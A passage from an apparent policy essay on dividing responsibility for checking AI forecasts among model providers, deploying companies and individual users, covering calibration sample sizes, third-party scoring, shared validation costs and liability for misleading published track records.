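| Provider publishes scored records by question type | High, but shared among all users | Knows the model and its versions, but not each user's question or stakes | Weak, because a poor record deters buyers |
| Deployer validates the system for its own use | Worthwhile if it makes many similar decisions | Knows its questions, prompts and settings | Strong if it bears the losses, weaker if customers do |
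| User checks the facts and fit of one forecast | Minutes or hours | Knows the decision and often the local facts | Strong if the user has time and answers for the result |

A useful track record requires many forecasts. Suppose a provider scores 2,000 and divides them evenly among 20 types of question and five bands of probability. Each combination then has 20 forecasts, and the standard error for a 45% forecast is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 275 forecasts per combination, or 27,500 in all. A provider can automate much of this work, but a user such as a haulage company could not reasonably attempt it.

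The larger problem is that providers have little incentive to verify their models' forecasts. They rarely publish calibration figures, and one that did could pick easy questions or use backtests whose answers had leaked to the model. An outside body should therefore choose questions about events that are still undecided and score the forecasts itself, as ForecastBench does. Large customers could also refuse to buy a model without these scores, or write the scores into the contract.

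Deployers have to validate a model themselves because their prompts, search settings and questions can change its results. Small companies can share the cost. If 40 haulage firms commission one trial of 300 questions about diesel for 4,000, each pays 100. Decisions like *Moffatt* give deployers a reason to test a chatbot before putting it on their websites when their customers would bear the loss. A private person who asks a chatbot for a forecast has no deployer to validate it for her, so she depends on the provider's record more than anyone else does.

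Users should verify what they can check better than anyone else. For example, only the manager who requested a forecast involving a refinery can tell whether the system answered her question or a looser one, and she can phone the refinery more easily than a provider with millions of users can. But her employer has to give her the time to check and the authority to reject the forecast. Otherwise she will be blamed for errors that she had no time to find or no authority to act on.

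Making the provider pay for every forecast that fails would be simpler, but it would make the provider an insurer. Even a perfectly calibrated provider would have to charge for losses whose size it doesn't know, and users would have less reason to check the forecasts. Making the provider liable for a misleading record instead avoids these problems. If a provider publishes that its 45% forecasts on fuel come true 45% of the time when the real figure is 25%, it has made a false statement about its own product, much as Air Canada did about its refunds.

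Under this division, the manager is responsible for the loss if the outage was invented and she never made the call. Her company is responsible if it turned off the system's search to save money, and the provider is responsible if its published record was misleading. If all three did their part and the price did not rise, the company loses 30,000 through no one's fault.
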